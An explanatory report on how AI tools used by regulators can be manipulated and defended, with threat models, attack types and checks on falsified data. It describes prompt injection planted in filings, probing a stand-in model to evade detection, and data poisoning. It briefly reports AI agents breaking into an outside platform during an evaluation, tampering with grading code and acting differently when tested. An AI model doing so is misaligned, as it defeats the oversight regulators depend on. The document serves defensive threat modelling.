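# Security of AI-Run Regulatory Tools: How They Can Be Manipulated and How to Defend Them

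## What AI-run regulatory tools do and why they attract attack

An AI-run regulatory tool is software that does part of a public authority's oversight work with machine learning (programs that infer patterns from past examples) or a language model (a program that reads and writes text). Securities regulators, environmental agencies, bank supervisors and medicines agencies use such tools to read filings, score risk, choose whom to inspect and draft documents. The people and firms being overseen (the supervised parties) supply most of the material the tools work on, and some of them gain when a tool gets the answer wrong. A secure tool must therefore work even when people try to manipulate it.

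A tool can make two kinds of error: a false clear, where it passes a case that breaks the rules, and a false alarm, where it flags a case that follows them. An attacker usually wants a false clear for itself, though a firm could also profit from a false alarm about a competitor.

### One filing, five stages

A hypothetical plant that produces hazardous waste must report every year how much it produced and where the waste went. At intake, the agency's system receives the report, converts scanned pages to text and attaches them to the plant's record. In the reading or scoring stage, a language model may extract the quantities and summarise the notes, while a machine-learning model compares the figures with those of plants that inspectors caught breaking the rules in the past and produces a risk score. At the decision stage, a person or a preset threshold determines, based on the score, whether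 to inspect the plant. The agency then visits the plant, sends a warning letter, issues a permit or does nothing. Finally, it learns from the outcome by adding the inspector's findings to the data it later uses to retrain the model.

That last stage misses scores that are wrongly low, because no inspector visits the plant and no finding comes back to show the error. An authority sees these false clears only if it also checks cases that the tool passed. A pilot at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does a little of this. FDA (2026) reported about 46 one-day "inspectional assessments" of lower-risk sites by late April 2026, most of which confirmed compliance. The agency plans to use the results, including mismatches between registered and actual operations, to target later oversight. But it picked the sites by risk criteria rather than at random, and an inspector sees less in one day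 than in a full inspection, so these mostly clean visits are weak evidence that low ratings are right.

### How much the tools decide

Tools differ in how much of the decision they leave to officials. A ranking tool puts cases in order, and staff work down from the top. A recommending tool proposes an outcome for a case, which an official accepts or rejects. A deciding tool produces the outcome without an official looking at the case first.

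In practice, the difference between ranking, recommending and deciding is not always clear. When staff can inspect only a few hundred of ten thousand sites, a ranking tool in effect decides the cases at the bottom of the list, because nobody opens them. A recommending tool comes close to deciding if officials approve nearly everything it proposes. A security assessment should therefore identify which cases no human will read, whatever the authority calls the tool.

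The volume of securities filings shows why regulators want help from AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives more than 4,500 filings a day, according to slides by Gerig. It uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and insider trading (Karanicolas, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*). A separate surveillance system searches trading data for unusual patterns and relationships among traders, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight*. As described, these tools flag possible problems but do not make decisions. However, outsiders cannot check the full list of the SEC's AI uses. The *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan*, by the SEC's chief AI officer, Szczepanik (2025), provides for leaving some uses out of the public inventory where disclosure would conflict with law or government policy.

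The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses AI to rank sites for inspection. *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, October 2025) listed enforcement targeting as a proof of concept, based on an inventory from August 2024. The agency's 2025 inventory has 82 entries. A law firm's analysis of it, *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026), found only one deployed tool that the EPA classes as high-impact. That tool, trained on past compliance data, ranks large generators of hazardous waste for inspection and enforcement. Another tool, not yet deployed, would review documents, photos and videos for breaches of lead-paint rules. The EPA intends to have AI draft enforcement actions in the lead-paint programme, which would move the AI's role there from ranking to recommending, while officials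 make the final determination.

The best-described case in bank supervision is Brazil. Its central bank supervises close to 1,900 entities and has about ten AI-based tools in production, according to the World Bank report *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025). One tool, ADAM, can search up to three million credit exposures for those where a bank may have recognised too little expected loss, and supervisors then review the results. Another, AXIS, uses language models to extract auditors' reports from PDF financial statements. Boeddu and colleagues consider the bank's tools particularly valuable for lower-risk entities that may not get priority for full inspections. If a tool wrongly cleared one of these entities, the error would also last longer than elsewhere, because fewer people would come across it. Brazil is ahead of most of its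 peers. Of 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies that the World Bank surveyed, 11% used AI in core supervision, and most of the others were at a very early stage or had barely begun.

The FDA's main tool is Elsa, a language-model assistant launched in June 2025. At launch, the FDA said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols and identify high-priority inspection targets. With version 4.0, in May 2026, the agency began connecting Elsa to a platform that merges more than 40 sources of application and submission data. The FDA says human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* also quotes a spokesperson as saying that the agency's AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) do not make regulatory decisions.

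However, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told a conference in May 2026 that the one-day visits go to "low risk facilities that our AI is identifying as low risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026). The FDA's own release on the pilot does not mention AI and lists criteria such as product type and earlier inspection results. If Makary's account is right, the software's rating helps determine who gets the lighter visit, which makes a low rating worth money to a company, although investigators can extend the visit. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, by the lawyer Turow (2026), reports that officials at the same conference acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about promotional material, although the agency had publicly denied using it for enforcement communications. They also described an inspection driven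 entirely by AI as still theoretical.

None of these authorities describes a tool that makes the final decision on a case, but their descriptions are not always consistent. US federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI, under an executive order that FDA (2026) cites, which is relevant when looking up the current US inventories.

### Proposals to hand over more

In *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) at the World Bank expect supervisory processes that need no professional judgment to be automated end to end soon, with humans still making all critical decisions.

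In a more ambitious proposal, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will take over many of firms' compliance tasks, such as running required tests, compiling reports and disclosing incidents. They call this automated compliance. They focus on laws that regulate AI itself, and their best-known device is the "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once a tool exists that makes compliance cheap. Their sample wording, for a test for dangerous AI models, requires a tool with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a cost of at most $10,000 per evaluation, though these figures are placeholders.

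Two of their other ideas matter more for security. First, a firm that properly runs an approved compliance AI might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied, subject to rebuttal. Second, the firm's AI could request guidance from the regulator's AI and get an answer almost at once. The business information would be stored so that no human regulator reads it unless it becomes relevant to a dispute.

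The presumption would make being wrongly cleared worth far more to a firm than one missed inspection. The instant guidance would let a firm ask the same question in many slightly different forms and find where the answer changes. No human would read the exchange, so nobody would notice unless the authority had built a check for this.

O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the protection to firms that give the compliance AI misleading information or knowingly manipulate it, and they write that such systems "should ideally be robust to such attempts at manipulation". They note in a footnote that a malicious developer could use an automated test for dangerous capabilities as a training signal for building those capabilities. They want rules that limit abuse by either side, and they would keep many governance tasks exclusively human, but they leave open how to make the systems robust. A tool that fails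 on only 1% of ordinary cases can still fail on nearly every case designed to fool it, so a low error rate does not show that the tool is robust.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) treats delegation as a legal question and borrows from US administrative law, which legislatures and courts use to control expert agencies that know more than they do. On that model, an AI should receive a specific, limited task under a clear guiding principle. Some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or military uses of autonomous AI, might stay with humans or under their close instruction. The AI should give its true reasons and follow a set procedure, so that reviewers can check the process even where they cannot judge the substance. It should also consider and respond to public input. In one example, an AI researches and proposes the threshold at which a developer must run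 a comprehensive risk evaluation, and an accountable human accepts or rejects the proposal.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it concerns a delegate whose aims depart from those of its principal. The danger here is different, because a tool under attack may have the right aims but false evidence. The duty to give reasons then helps only if a reviewer checks the reasons against independent facts, since a model can produce a well-reasoned argument from a forged figure. Public input, which Caputo wants for legitimacy and local knowledge, also gives interested parties another way to influence the model's inputs.

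### Why these tools make unusual targets

Many AI systems face hostile input. Spammers write the messages that a spam filter reads, profit when one gets through and adjust when one does not. Supervised parties are in the same position, with more money at stake per message. The authority's position is harder than a mail provider's, mostly because of the law. A mail provider can block a sender, but an authority generally has to accept a filing from anyone with a duty or a right to file, and it usually has to give reasons when it decides against them. Honest applicants need those reasons to correct their mistakes, but dishonest applicants can use them to learn how to avoid detection.

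Repeated filing adds to this, because many firms file every quarter or year, often through advisers who see the results of many clients. Turow advises companies to run submissions through AI before filing and reports that manufacturers are building their own tools to do so. The practice is lawful and sensible, and it probably improves many filings. But it also gives a firm a stand-in for the regulator's model, so the firm can revise a filing until the stand-in stops flagging a problem, even if the problem remains.

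Unlike a spam filter, the authority can demand records, enter premises and penalise false statements. But it cannot treat every oddity as an attack. Dohotaru and colleagues caution that poor data from supervised entities need not mean deliberate misreporting, and they trace much of it to missing reporting standards and weak data management.

### The basic types of attack

Six types cover most of what a defender has to plan for. An attacker can combine them.

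- False data is untrue material in a filing, a sensor feed or a public comment. The tool may work exactly as its designers intended and still reach the wrong result.
- Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It can enter at intake and take effect at the reading stage.
- Gaming means changing what the tool measures without changing the conduct it should detect. It may be perfectly legal.
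- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that the model later errs in the attacker's favour. The learning stage is the usual way in.
- Intrusion is unauthorised access to the computers, accounts or suppliers behind the tool, in order to read or alter the model, its data or its results.
- Overload means sending more material than the tool or its human reviewers can handle, so that checks come late or not at all.

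At the May 2026 conference, the FDA's Steven Musser noted that a current AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without considering the quality of the studies. Anyone who can add papers to the literature the tool reviews can change that count without touching the software.

### How much evidence there is

Official accounts of these tools, such as the EPA's strategy, the SEC's compliance plan and the FDA's announcements, cover uses and controls but give no count of attacks. Boeddu and colleagues asked authorities to rank the risks of using AI for supervision, which measures concern rather than incidents. Data security and privacy ranked first and cybersecurity second. Manipulation by the supervised institutions was not listed separately among the top six, though some respondents may have included it under cybersecurity.

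Attacks may be more common than they appear. A successful one leaves a false clear, which looks like any other pass in the files, and an authority that discovers an attack has good reason to keep the method secret.

Much of the usable evidence therefore comes from neighbouring fields: courts (including Brazilian cases of hidden instructions in filings), scientific peer review, and older automated monitoring such as emissions testing. This evidence is useful for understanding motive. Litigants and authors who suspect that a language model will read their text have much the same incentives as a supervised firm, and emissions testing involves the same kind of firms under the same kind of law. The evidence is less useful for estimating how often attacks succeed, because that depends on the particular model and the checks around it. Regulators may also be less able than courts to catch an attempt.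 The opposing party in a lawsuit reads the filing and has a strong reason to look for tricks, whereas a confidential submission to an agency may have no reader except the agency and its software.

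## Drawing up the threat model

To draw up a threat model for an AI-run regulatory tool, an authority writes down what it must protect, who the possible adversaries are, what each can reach and what each wants. It then estimates the damage if one succeeds and ranks the results. Inspectors should take part as well as security engineers, because the engineers may not know which figure on a waste report is easiest to falsify.

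### What to protect

Most authorities put correct decisions first, and the threat model needs separate entries for the two kinds of error. A false clear leaves leaking drums at a plant undetected, while a false alarm wastes an honest operator's time and may drive away customers. Different adversaries want each error. Lowering the score that triggers an inspection also reduces false clears but increases false alarms.

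A manipulated decision can be unlawful even if nobody suffers further harm. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that a US lender must tell a rejected applicant which factors it actually considered. If a hidden instruction changed the outcome, that notice is inaccurate. Authorities that must give reasons for their decisions run a similar risk.

Besides the filings, confidential records include the list of next month's inspections, the score above which a plant gets a visit, and the names of informants, any of which somebody would pay for. Availability matters most around deadlines, because if the tool fails in the week when most reports arrive, the agency must either delay everything or let cases through unread. An authority can lose public trust even without a successful attack, if firms come to believe that their competitors are fooling the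 tool.

### What people can reach

Access covers both what an adversary can change and what it knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists control over training data, the model, its source code and the data the finished model reads as separate capabilities. It also lists query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. A firm that files a report controls some of what the finished model reads, and it has something like query access whenever it learns the result. If the authority retrains the model on past cases, the firm also supplies training data.

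A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has almost none, and what Vassilev and colleagues call a gray-box attacker knows part of it. For a regulatory tool, it is safer to assume a gray-box attacker, because a firm knows the form, the rules and its own past results, and may have a stand-in model to practise on. In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers, Fatima considers black-box attacks more relevant because complete access is unrealistic. That may be right for a company guarding a commercial model.

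The authority should also list what the tool can access, because anyone who takes control of the tool through a submitted document gains the same access. In the consumer-credit system that Guda and colleagues describe, AI agents first ran under accounts with far more permissions than any single task required, and reviewers found permissions that no role justified. The FDA faces the same question about access as it connects Elsa to its merged data platform.

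### The adversaries

Supervised parties and their advisers are the largest group, and they have a lawful route to the tool because they write what it reads. Those who try to manipulate it mostly want to be wrongly cleared or to face lighter oversight. Some will lie and others will game the score, perhaps lawfully. The threat model should cover both, since either can leave the authority with the wrong result. Advisers increase the damage because a trick that works for one client can appear in fifty filings the next quarter.

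Authorized users can also exploit a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run office vending machines. Customers found creative ways to derail it, and at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Firms have less opportunity to haggle with a filing portal than customers have with an office shop, but the comparison becomes closer if a regulator's AI starts answering firms' questions, as O'Keefe and Frazier propose.

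Rivals want to trigger a false alarm against a competitor or see its secrets. They cannot normally change the competitor's filing, but they can send complaints, comment on an application or pay for studies that the tool will read. The authority cannot simply ignore such material, because honest complaints arrive the same way.

Criminals want money. They may steal unpublished filings to trade on, lock the agency's systems for ransom, or register a sham company and try to get it cleared. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents now let people with less technical expertise carry out cyberattacks they previously couldn't. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues intruders' methods, and its change log, *Updates* (2026), lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the campaigns added in October 2026.

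Foreign states have more patience and better hackers. They may want trade secrets, or safety inspectors' records that show where a country's plants and utilities are weak. A state may also want the tool to wrongly clear one of its own companies. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a report that attackers, most likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude-based agents for espionage. The report is evidence of capability, but not of an interest in regulators.

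Insiders have access to every stage. An official or contractor might sell the scoring thresholds, override a score or warn a plant before a visit, for a bribe, out of a grievance or to save work. The list of insiders should include former staff, who take their knowledge of the tool with them, sometimes to a supervised firm.

Suppliers build, host or update the tool, so they may know it better than the authority does. A supplier has a reason to play down weaknesses if it wants to keep its contract, and a reason to want supervised firms' filings to pass if it also sells those firms compliance software. An attacker may also break into an honest supplier's systems. The authority may not be able to detect tampering by inspecting the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations can often audit open-source code but may be unable to find flaws hidden in a model's weights (the numbers that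 determine its behaviour).

Only authorities that test AI need to include the systems under evaluation as adversaries in their threat models. These systems can interfere with their own tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into an outside platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. A system whose training rewarded high scores may change the grading code if it can reach it, and the authority can plan for this without settling whether the system wants anything. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already expects developers of the riskiest models to guard against a model copying itself out of their control. The developer is a separate adversary, with the same motives as any other supervised party.

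The table sets out what each adversary could do at each stage if the authority had no defence in place.

| Adversary | Aim | Intake | Reading or scoring | Decision | Action | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised parties and advisers | A false clear or lighter oversight | Write the filing or run the sensor | Choose the words and figures the model reads | See the result and contest it | Prepare the site for a visit | Supply past cases that become training data |
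| Rivals | A false alarm against a competitor, or its secrets | Send complaints, comments and studies | Choose the words of a complaint | Little | Press for enforcement | Leave a false alarm on the competitor's record |
| Criminals | Money | Send fake filings or infected files | Copy records through a stolen account | Alter a result through a stolen account | Sell inspection dates | Copy or corrupt stored data |
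| Foreign states | Secrets, disruption or a false clear for a national firm | File through firms they control | Read records unnoticed for a long time | Alter a few chosen results | Disrupt inspections | Corrupt data slowly |
| Insiders | Bribes, revenge or less work | Drop or swap a document | Change settings or leak thresholds | Override a score | Warn a firm or write a false finding | Mislabel outcomes |
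| Suppliers | Contracts, or an advantage for other clients | Run the portal or the text conversion | Build or host the model | Set default thresholds | Little | Retrain and update the model |
| AI systems under evaluation | A high score | Supply answers and logs | Behave differently when tested | Tamper with the grading code | Little | Distort the results that shape later tests |

### Ranking the results

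For each entry that applies, the authority should estimate how many people could try it, how much money and effort an attempt would take, how likely it is to work, how much harm would follow and how long it would take anyone to notice. A scale of high, medium and low is precise enough, since nobody has the data to give exact probabilities.

An agency that oversees hazardous waste would probably put false quantities first. Any plant can report them at almost no cost, and a mistaken clearance may stand for years. A foreign intrusion is much less likely, but it could expose every record at once, and exposed trade secrets cannot be made secret again. Such rare losses belong on a separate list, so that they are not overlooked because they are unlikely. The agency can delete the row on AI systems under evaluation.

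### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A tool's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to the damage that manipulation can do. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 reports, 200 of which contain serious violations. If it catches 90% of those 200 reports, it finds 180 and misses 20.

Now 50 of the 200 violators try a manipulation that works half the time. When it works, the tool passes the report. When it fails, the tool treats the report like any other. The expected misses are then:

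- 150 violators who file as before: 150 × 10% = 15
- 25 whose manipulation works: 25 × 100% = 25
- 25 whose manipulation fails: 25 × 10% = 2.5

The tool now misses 42.5 of the 200 violators on average, more than twice the original 20. It catches the other 157.5, or about 79%, but only 45% of the 50 who try the manipulation. A test on data without manipulated reports still gives a 90% detection rate, because the software has not changed.

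The general formula for the number of missed violators is V × m + A × s × (1 − m). V is the number of violators, m the share that the tool ordinarily misses, A the number who try the manipulation and s its success rate. The factor (1 − m) is included because the tool would have missed some of the manipulators anyway. With the same success rate, 10 attempts would give 24.5 misses, and attempts by all 200 violators would give 110. The authority can estimate s by testing, but A depends on how many firms learn of the trick and dare to use it.

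Even these figures may overstate how well the tool performs, because they don't account for differences between violators. The firms with the most to hide have the most reason to try manipulating it, so the tool could miss a larger share of the harm than of the cases. On the other hand, a failed attempt might leave traces that expose the firm. If every failed attempt led to detection, the expected number of misses would fall to 40.

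The extra 22.5 errors would lower overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 reports that the tool gets right, by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Even a useless tool that passed every report would score 98%.

An authority should ask what a claimed performance figure measures, on which data, and whether anyone was trying to fool the tool when it was measured. It needs at least two catch rates, one for ordinary violations and one for violations that an informed opponent has tried to disguise. It should be wary of choosing a tool on accuracy alone, because Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to do worse against deliberate attacks.

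### Frameworks to start from

Four existing frameworks can save a practitioner work, but none fully covers an opponent who lawfully supplies the data. They are most useful for checking a table the authority has already filled in itself.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the best source for technical vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the AI's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The three main goals it lists are disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. These match three of the four things to protect, leaving out public trust. The taxonomy also covers indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instructions. For example, a firm might hide instructions in a report that an official asks a tool to summarise.

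However, they define an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives, and a tool that correctly reads a forged figure has arguably not misperformed. They also leave conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies, and they deliberately don't cover how an organisation should decide which risks to accept, so the authority still has to rank the risks itself.

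ATLAS, kept by the US non-profit organisation MITRE, is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It is growing quickly, from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to roughly 101 in the May 2026 release (CyberDefenders, *MITRE ATLAS*). Each technique is rated by the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by this rating, which helps with ranking the techniques. One group covers preparation, including training a substitute model offline to work out how to get past the real one.

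Fatima recommends ATLAS for a first threat analysis, to find the interfaces that are prone to attack. For a regulator, one of those interfaces is the filing form, which the supervised party can use without breaking in. ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI, so it is of little help with a plausible false number typed into the correct box. MITRE's newer Fight Fraud Framework may fit better. MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* describe it as a model of the tactics and techniques of people who commit fraud. Since it deals with fraud, the regulator would still have to add lawful ways of gaming the system.

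Unlike the other frameworks, Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law, though it does not apply yet. It sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems. The requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Annex III covers only eight areas, such as the administration of justice, so a tool that ranks factories for inspection may fall outside the Act's strictest duties.

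Paragraph 5 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. A supervised firm is authorised to file, but arguably not to steer the result, and the paragraph also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, so it probably covers a hidden instruction in a filing. It less clearly covers a false figure, because that exploits no flaw in the software.

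Article 10, the Act's article on data, does not clearly fill the gap either. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) traces the risk of erroneous data to Article 10 and data poisoning to Article 15. But Article 10 concerns the data used to train, validate and test a system, so a false figure in a new filing falls outside it unless the authority later trains on that filing.

Paragraph 4 may help, since it requires resilience to errors arising in the system's environment. It also calls for both technical and organisational measures. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that paragraph 5 mentions no organisational measures. This matters because site visits and checks against other records are among the main defences against a false filing. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the attacks named in paragraph 5 don't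 fit AI agents well, because someone can steer an agent into harm through a series of actions that are each innocent on their own.

Article 15 also requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and how they measured it. Nolte and colleagues observe that the Act does not define the measure, so the provider of the tool in the example could truthfully declare 90% accuracy. Providers must also disclose known or foreseeable conditions that could affect the system's behaviour. An authority buying a tool could insist that this disclosure include the tool's catch rate under manipulation.

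Guda and colleagues come closest to a regulator's situation. They describe AI agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product and then pass, refer or reject them. About four in five cases finish the same day, against a median of two to three days before. From six kinds of threat and the legal duties attached to them, the paper derives five conditions for every case:

- Every step carries the same case number.
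- Agents use only the tools allowed for their task.
- The policy they apply is the approved, current version.
- The model sees only extracted fields, with personal data removed.
- The full basis of the decision can be rebuilt from the case number.

A final check sends the case to a person unless all five conditions hold. Guda and colleagues prove that this check is exact, provided no tool or model runs outside the controlled route, the permission and policy records are correct, and nobody can alter the log. The operating records are confidential, so outsiders cannot confirm how well the system works in practice.

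In the failure they consider most consequential, the agents kept applying an outdated policy while its replacement waited for approval. No attacker was involved, and internal auditors discovered the error. An authority that copies the five conditions would have a good record of what its tool did and why.

It would not learn whether the evidence was true. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly documented case can still contain a wrong decision. To catch prompt injection, they propose comparing the factors in the record with those the policy requires, but they concede that this would miss a manipulation consistent with the policy, such as a false figure. If the policy is to inspect plants that produce more than 20 tonnes of waste, and a plant produces 50 but reports 5, the record will show the right policy correctly applied to the reported number.

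## Checking that reports, sensor data and public comments are genuine

Even a perfect model can miss a plant that produces 50 tonnes of hazardous waste and reports 5. Suppose 1,000 plants submit otherwise identical reports of 5 tonnes each, and 20 of the reports are falsified. A scoring model gives identical reports the same score, so at best it can assign each one a 2% chance of being falsified. A larger model or more training data will not improve on that. To identify the falsified reports, the agency needs information that the plants did not supply, such as the weight recorded at the disposal site.

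A firm that falsifies a report carelessly may leave traces, such as figures that are too smooth or that repeat last year's, and a good model can detect them. But once the firm learns what these traces are, it can remove them, which costs much less than treating the waste.

Authorities receive false figures from firms they know. They also receive thousands of comments and complaints, some under the names of people who didn't write them. Different checks work for these two problems.

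### Falsified measurements

Some of the best evidence on falsified measurements comes from China. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that superiors there have judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005. For years, cities reported their own air quality, before China switched to automatic monitoring city by city.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) uses those staggered dates to estimate how much pollution the earlier reports had left out. It makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after monitoring became automatic, a method called regression discontinuity. Pollution itself should not change suddenly on the day the equipment does, so a jump on that day reflects a change in reporting. Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by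 35% immediately and stayed higher.

If the new readings were correct, the old ones had missed about 26% of the pollution (1 − 1/1.35). Part of the gap could come from differences between instruments. But underreporting was larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, which is consistent with officials understating the figures where they had more to hide. Residents also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the change, so the false figures had probably left some of them unprotected.

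Because the dirtiest cities tended to hide the most, an AI tool working from the old figures would have underrated the places that most needed attention. A uniform error would have been less harmful, since a ranking by pollution would still have been in the right order if every city had underreported by a quarter.

Automation stopped officials from writing down false numbers, but they could still tamper with the sensors. Fisman and colleagues cite environment ministry reports that spraying water near the sensors was a common tactic. In Xi'an, officials blocked the samplers, and sometimes unblocked them when the readings became implausibly low. *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (Yang, 2026) reports that tampering in Linfen lowered the readings by 30 to 50%. The authorities there detained 16 people in 2018, including staff of the private company that ran the monitors, and a former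 director received a two-year prison sentence.

That company was one of six that the central government had put in charge of nearly 1,500 monitoring stations in 2016. The government chose and paid the companies itself so that cities would have no influence over them. Fisman and colleagues argue that many cities gained influence anyway by offering the companies other work. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to the company running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The rise came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

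After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings from its ground stations fell, but satellite measurements did not change. Air pollution enforcement also fell for firms within 15 kilometres of a station, so the false readings may have protected polluters as well as officials. By a rough calculation, collusion undid 65 to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities involved.

Yang finds the link between reform and contracts convincing but has doubts about the link between contracts and manipulation. The satellite data average pollution over squares 10 kilometres wide. If a city moved dirty activity from beside a station to a few kilometres away, the station would correctly show cleaner air and the satellite would show no change. Cities do favour monitored areas in this way. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024)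 found that pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. A city might also hire the company that already runs its stations simply because it is convenient. The Linfen case shows that an operator's staff can take part in tampering, but how often this happens is much less certain. The reform was still progress because, as Yang points out, it made manipulation more expensive by forcing officials to hand out real contracts to get it.

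An operator can also mislead a regulator by recording nothing. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* describes a way to detect this in the United States by testing whether monitors stop sampling on days when the local government itself has forecast bad air. At one monitor in Jersey City, the sampling rate was 33% lower on days with a pollution alert. A tool that skips missing readings, or fills them with the average of the other days, would make the air there look cleaner than it was. The tool should therefore treat gaps as evidence, and give more weight to gaps on days when the operator expected a bad reading.

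The Volkswagen case shows that readings can mislead even when the instruments work and nobody alters the results. In 2015, US regulators announced that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not recognise a test.

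### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact record | The figure itself, or the key may be stolen |
| Outside time stamp | The record existed by that time | The content, and when the measurement took place |
| Tamper-evident sensor | Nobody opened the device or changed its software without leaving a trace | The sample of air, water or waste that reached it |
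| Comparison with an independent source | Two parties with different interests report the same thing | Anything that both miss or that the less precise source cannot detect |
| Surprise inspection | What an inspector found at one place on one day | What happens there on other days |

To sign a record digitally, the sender's software first reduces it to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the record. The software then uses the sender's secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Neither step compares the reported amount of waste with the actual amount, so a plant can sign a report of 5 tonnes when the true figure is 50.

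Proposals for signed evidence sometimes claim more than this. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for AI systems based on hashed, time-stamped and signed evidence. Outsiders could recompute the hashes to confirm that nobody had replaced a document since the decision, which would be useful in a dispute. Saparning also writes that the design prevents paper compliance and the gaming of metrics. However, before scoring a system, the software would check that the required evidence is present, correctly hashed and internally consistent, and a carefully forged test report would pass these checks.

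Signatures are still useful, mainly because they make it harder for a plant to disown a false report. The plant cannot later claim that the agency's portal garbled its figure, or replace an old report unnoticed after an accident. A bribed official cannot swap the file unnoticed either, as long as someone outside the agency holds a copy of the hash. If the agency later discovers the missing 45 tonnes, it can show who approved which number.

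A tamper-evident sensor can sign each reading as it takes it, which protects the data between the instrument and the agency. The sensor's surroundings are then the easiest thing to manipulate, as in Xi'an. A camera on the inlet and a second sensor that the operator cannot reach both help. Yang suggests searching the data for missing periods, sudden drops, unusual falls at night and malfunction reports, and testing whether these become more common when pollution surges. An AI tool could do this well. A real fault can look the same, so the result should be treated only as a reason to visit the station.

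An independent source is usually the better investment for anything that leaves records elsewhere. When a plant ships waste, the haulier records the load and the disposal site weighs it, so a plant that reports 5 tonnes and ships 50 needs both of them to lie as well. The comparison fails if all three have the same owner, or if the plant dumps the other 45 tonnes illegally and nobody weighs them. To detect dumping, the agency could compare reported waste with the raw materials the plant buys. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not whose record is wrong, and the plant may have reported honestly.

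Monitors can also gradually lose their independence, as the Chinese contracts suggest. An authority that relies on outside monitors should know what other business they do with the parties they monitor, and should probably forbid it. Fisman and colleagues know of no public explanation for why China's government did not ban such business, and speculate that a ban might have discouraged bidders.

Surprise inspection is the only check in the table that involves visiting the site, and it is expensive. Its deterrent effect depends on the chance of a visit, the chance that the visit exposes the fraud, and the penalty. Suppose a plant saves $50,000 a year by underreporting. If the agency visits 5% of plants a year without warning and detects 80% of the fraud at the plants it visits, the plant has a 4% chance of exposure each year. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the penalty is above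 $1.25 million ($50,000 ÷ 0.04). A plant that cheats for ten years still has about a two-in-three chance of never being caught (0.96 to the tenth power).

Agencies can raise those odds by sending most inspectors to sites where independent sources disagree with the report, while few can raise them much by hiring more inspectors. Agencies still need to choose some sites at random, for the same reason that they need random audits of the tool's own decisions. Visits must also stay secret, so an insider who sells inspection dates is a threat here too.

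The hazardous-waste agency should start with the comparison with disposal records, because software can run it on every plant at little cost. The agency can add signatures at the same time, since they are also cheap. Special sensors make sense only where the agency already depends on continuous readings.

### Floods of public comments

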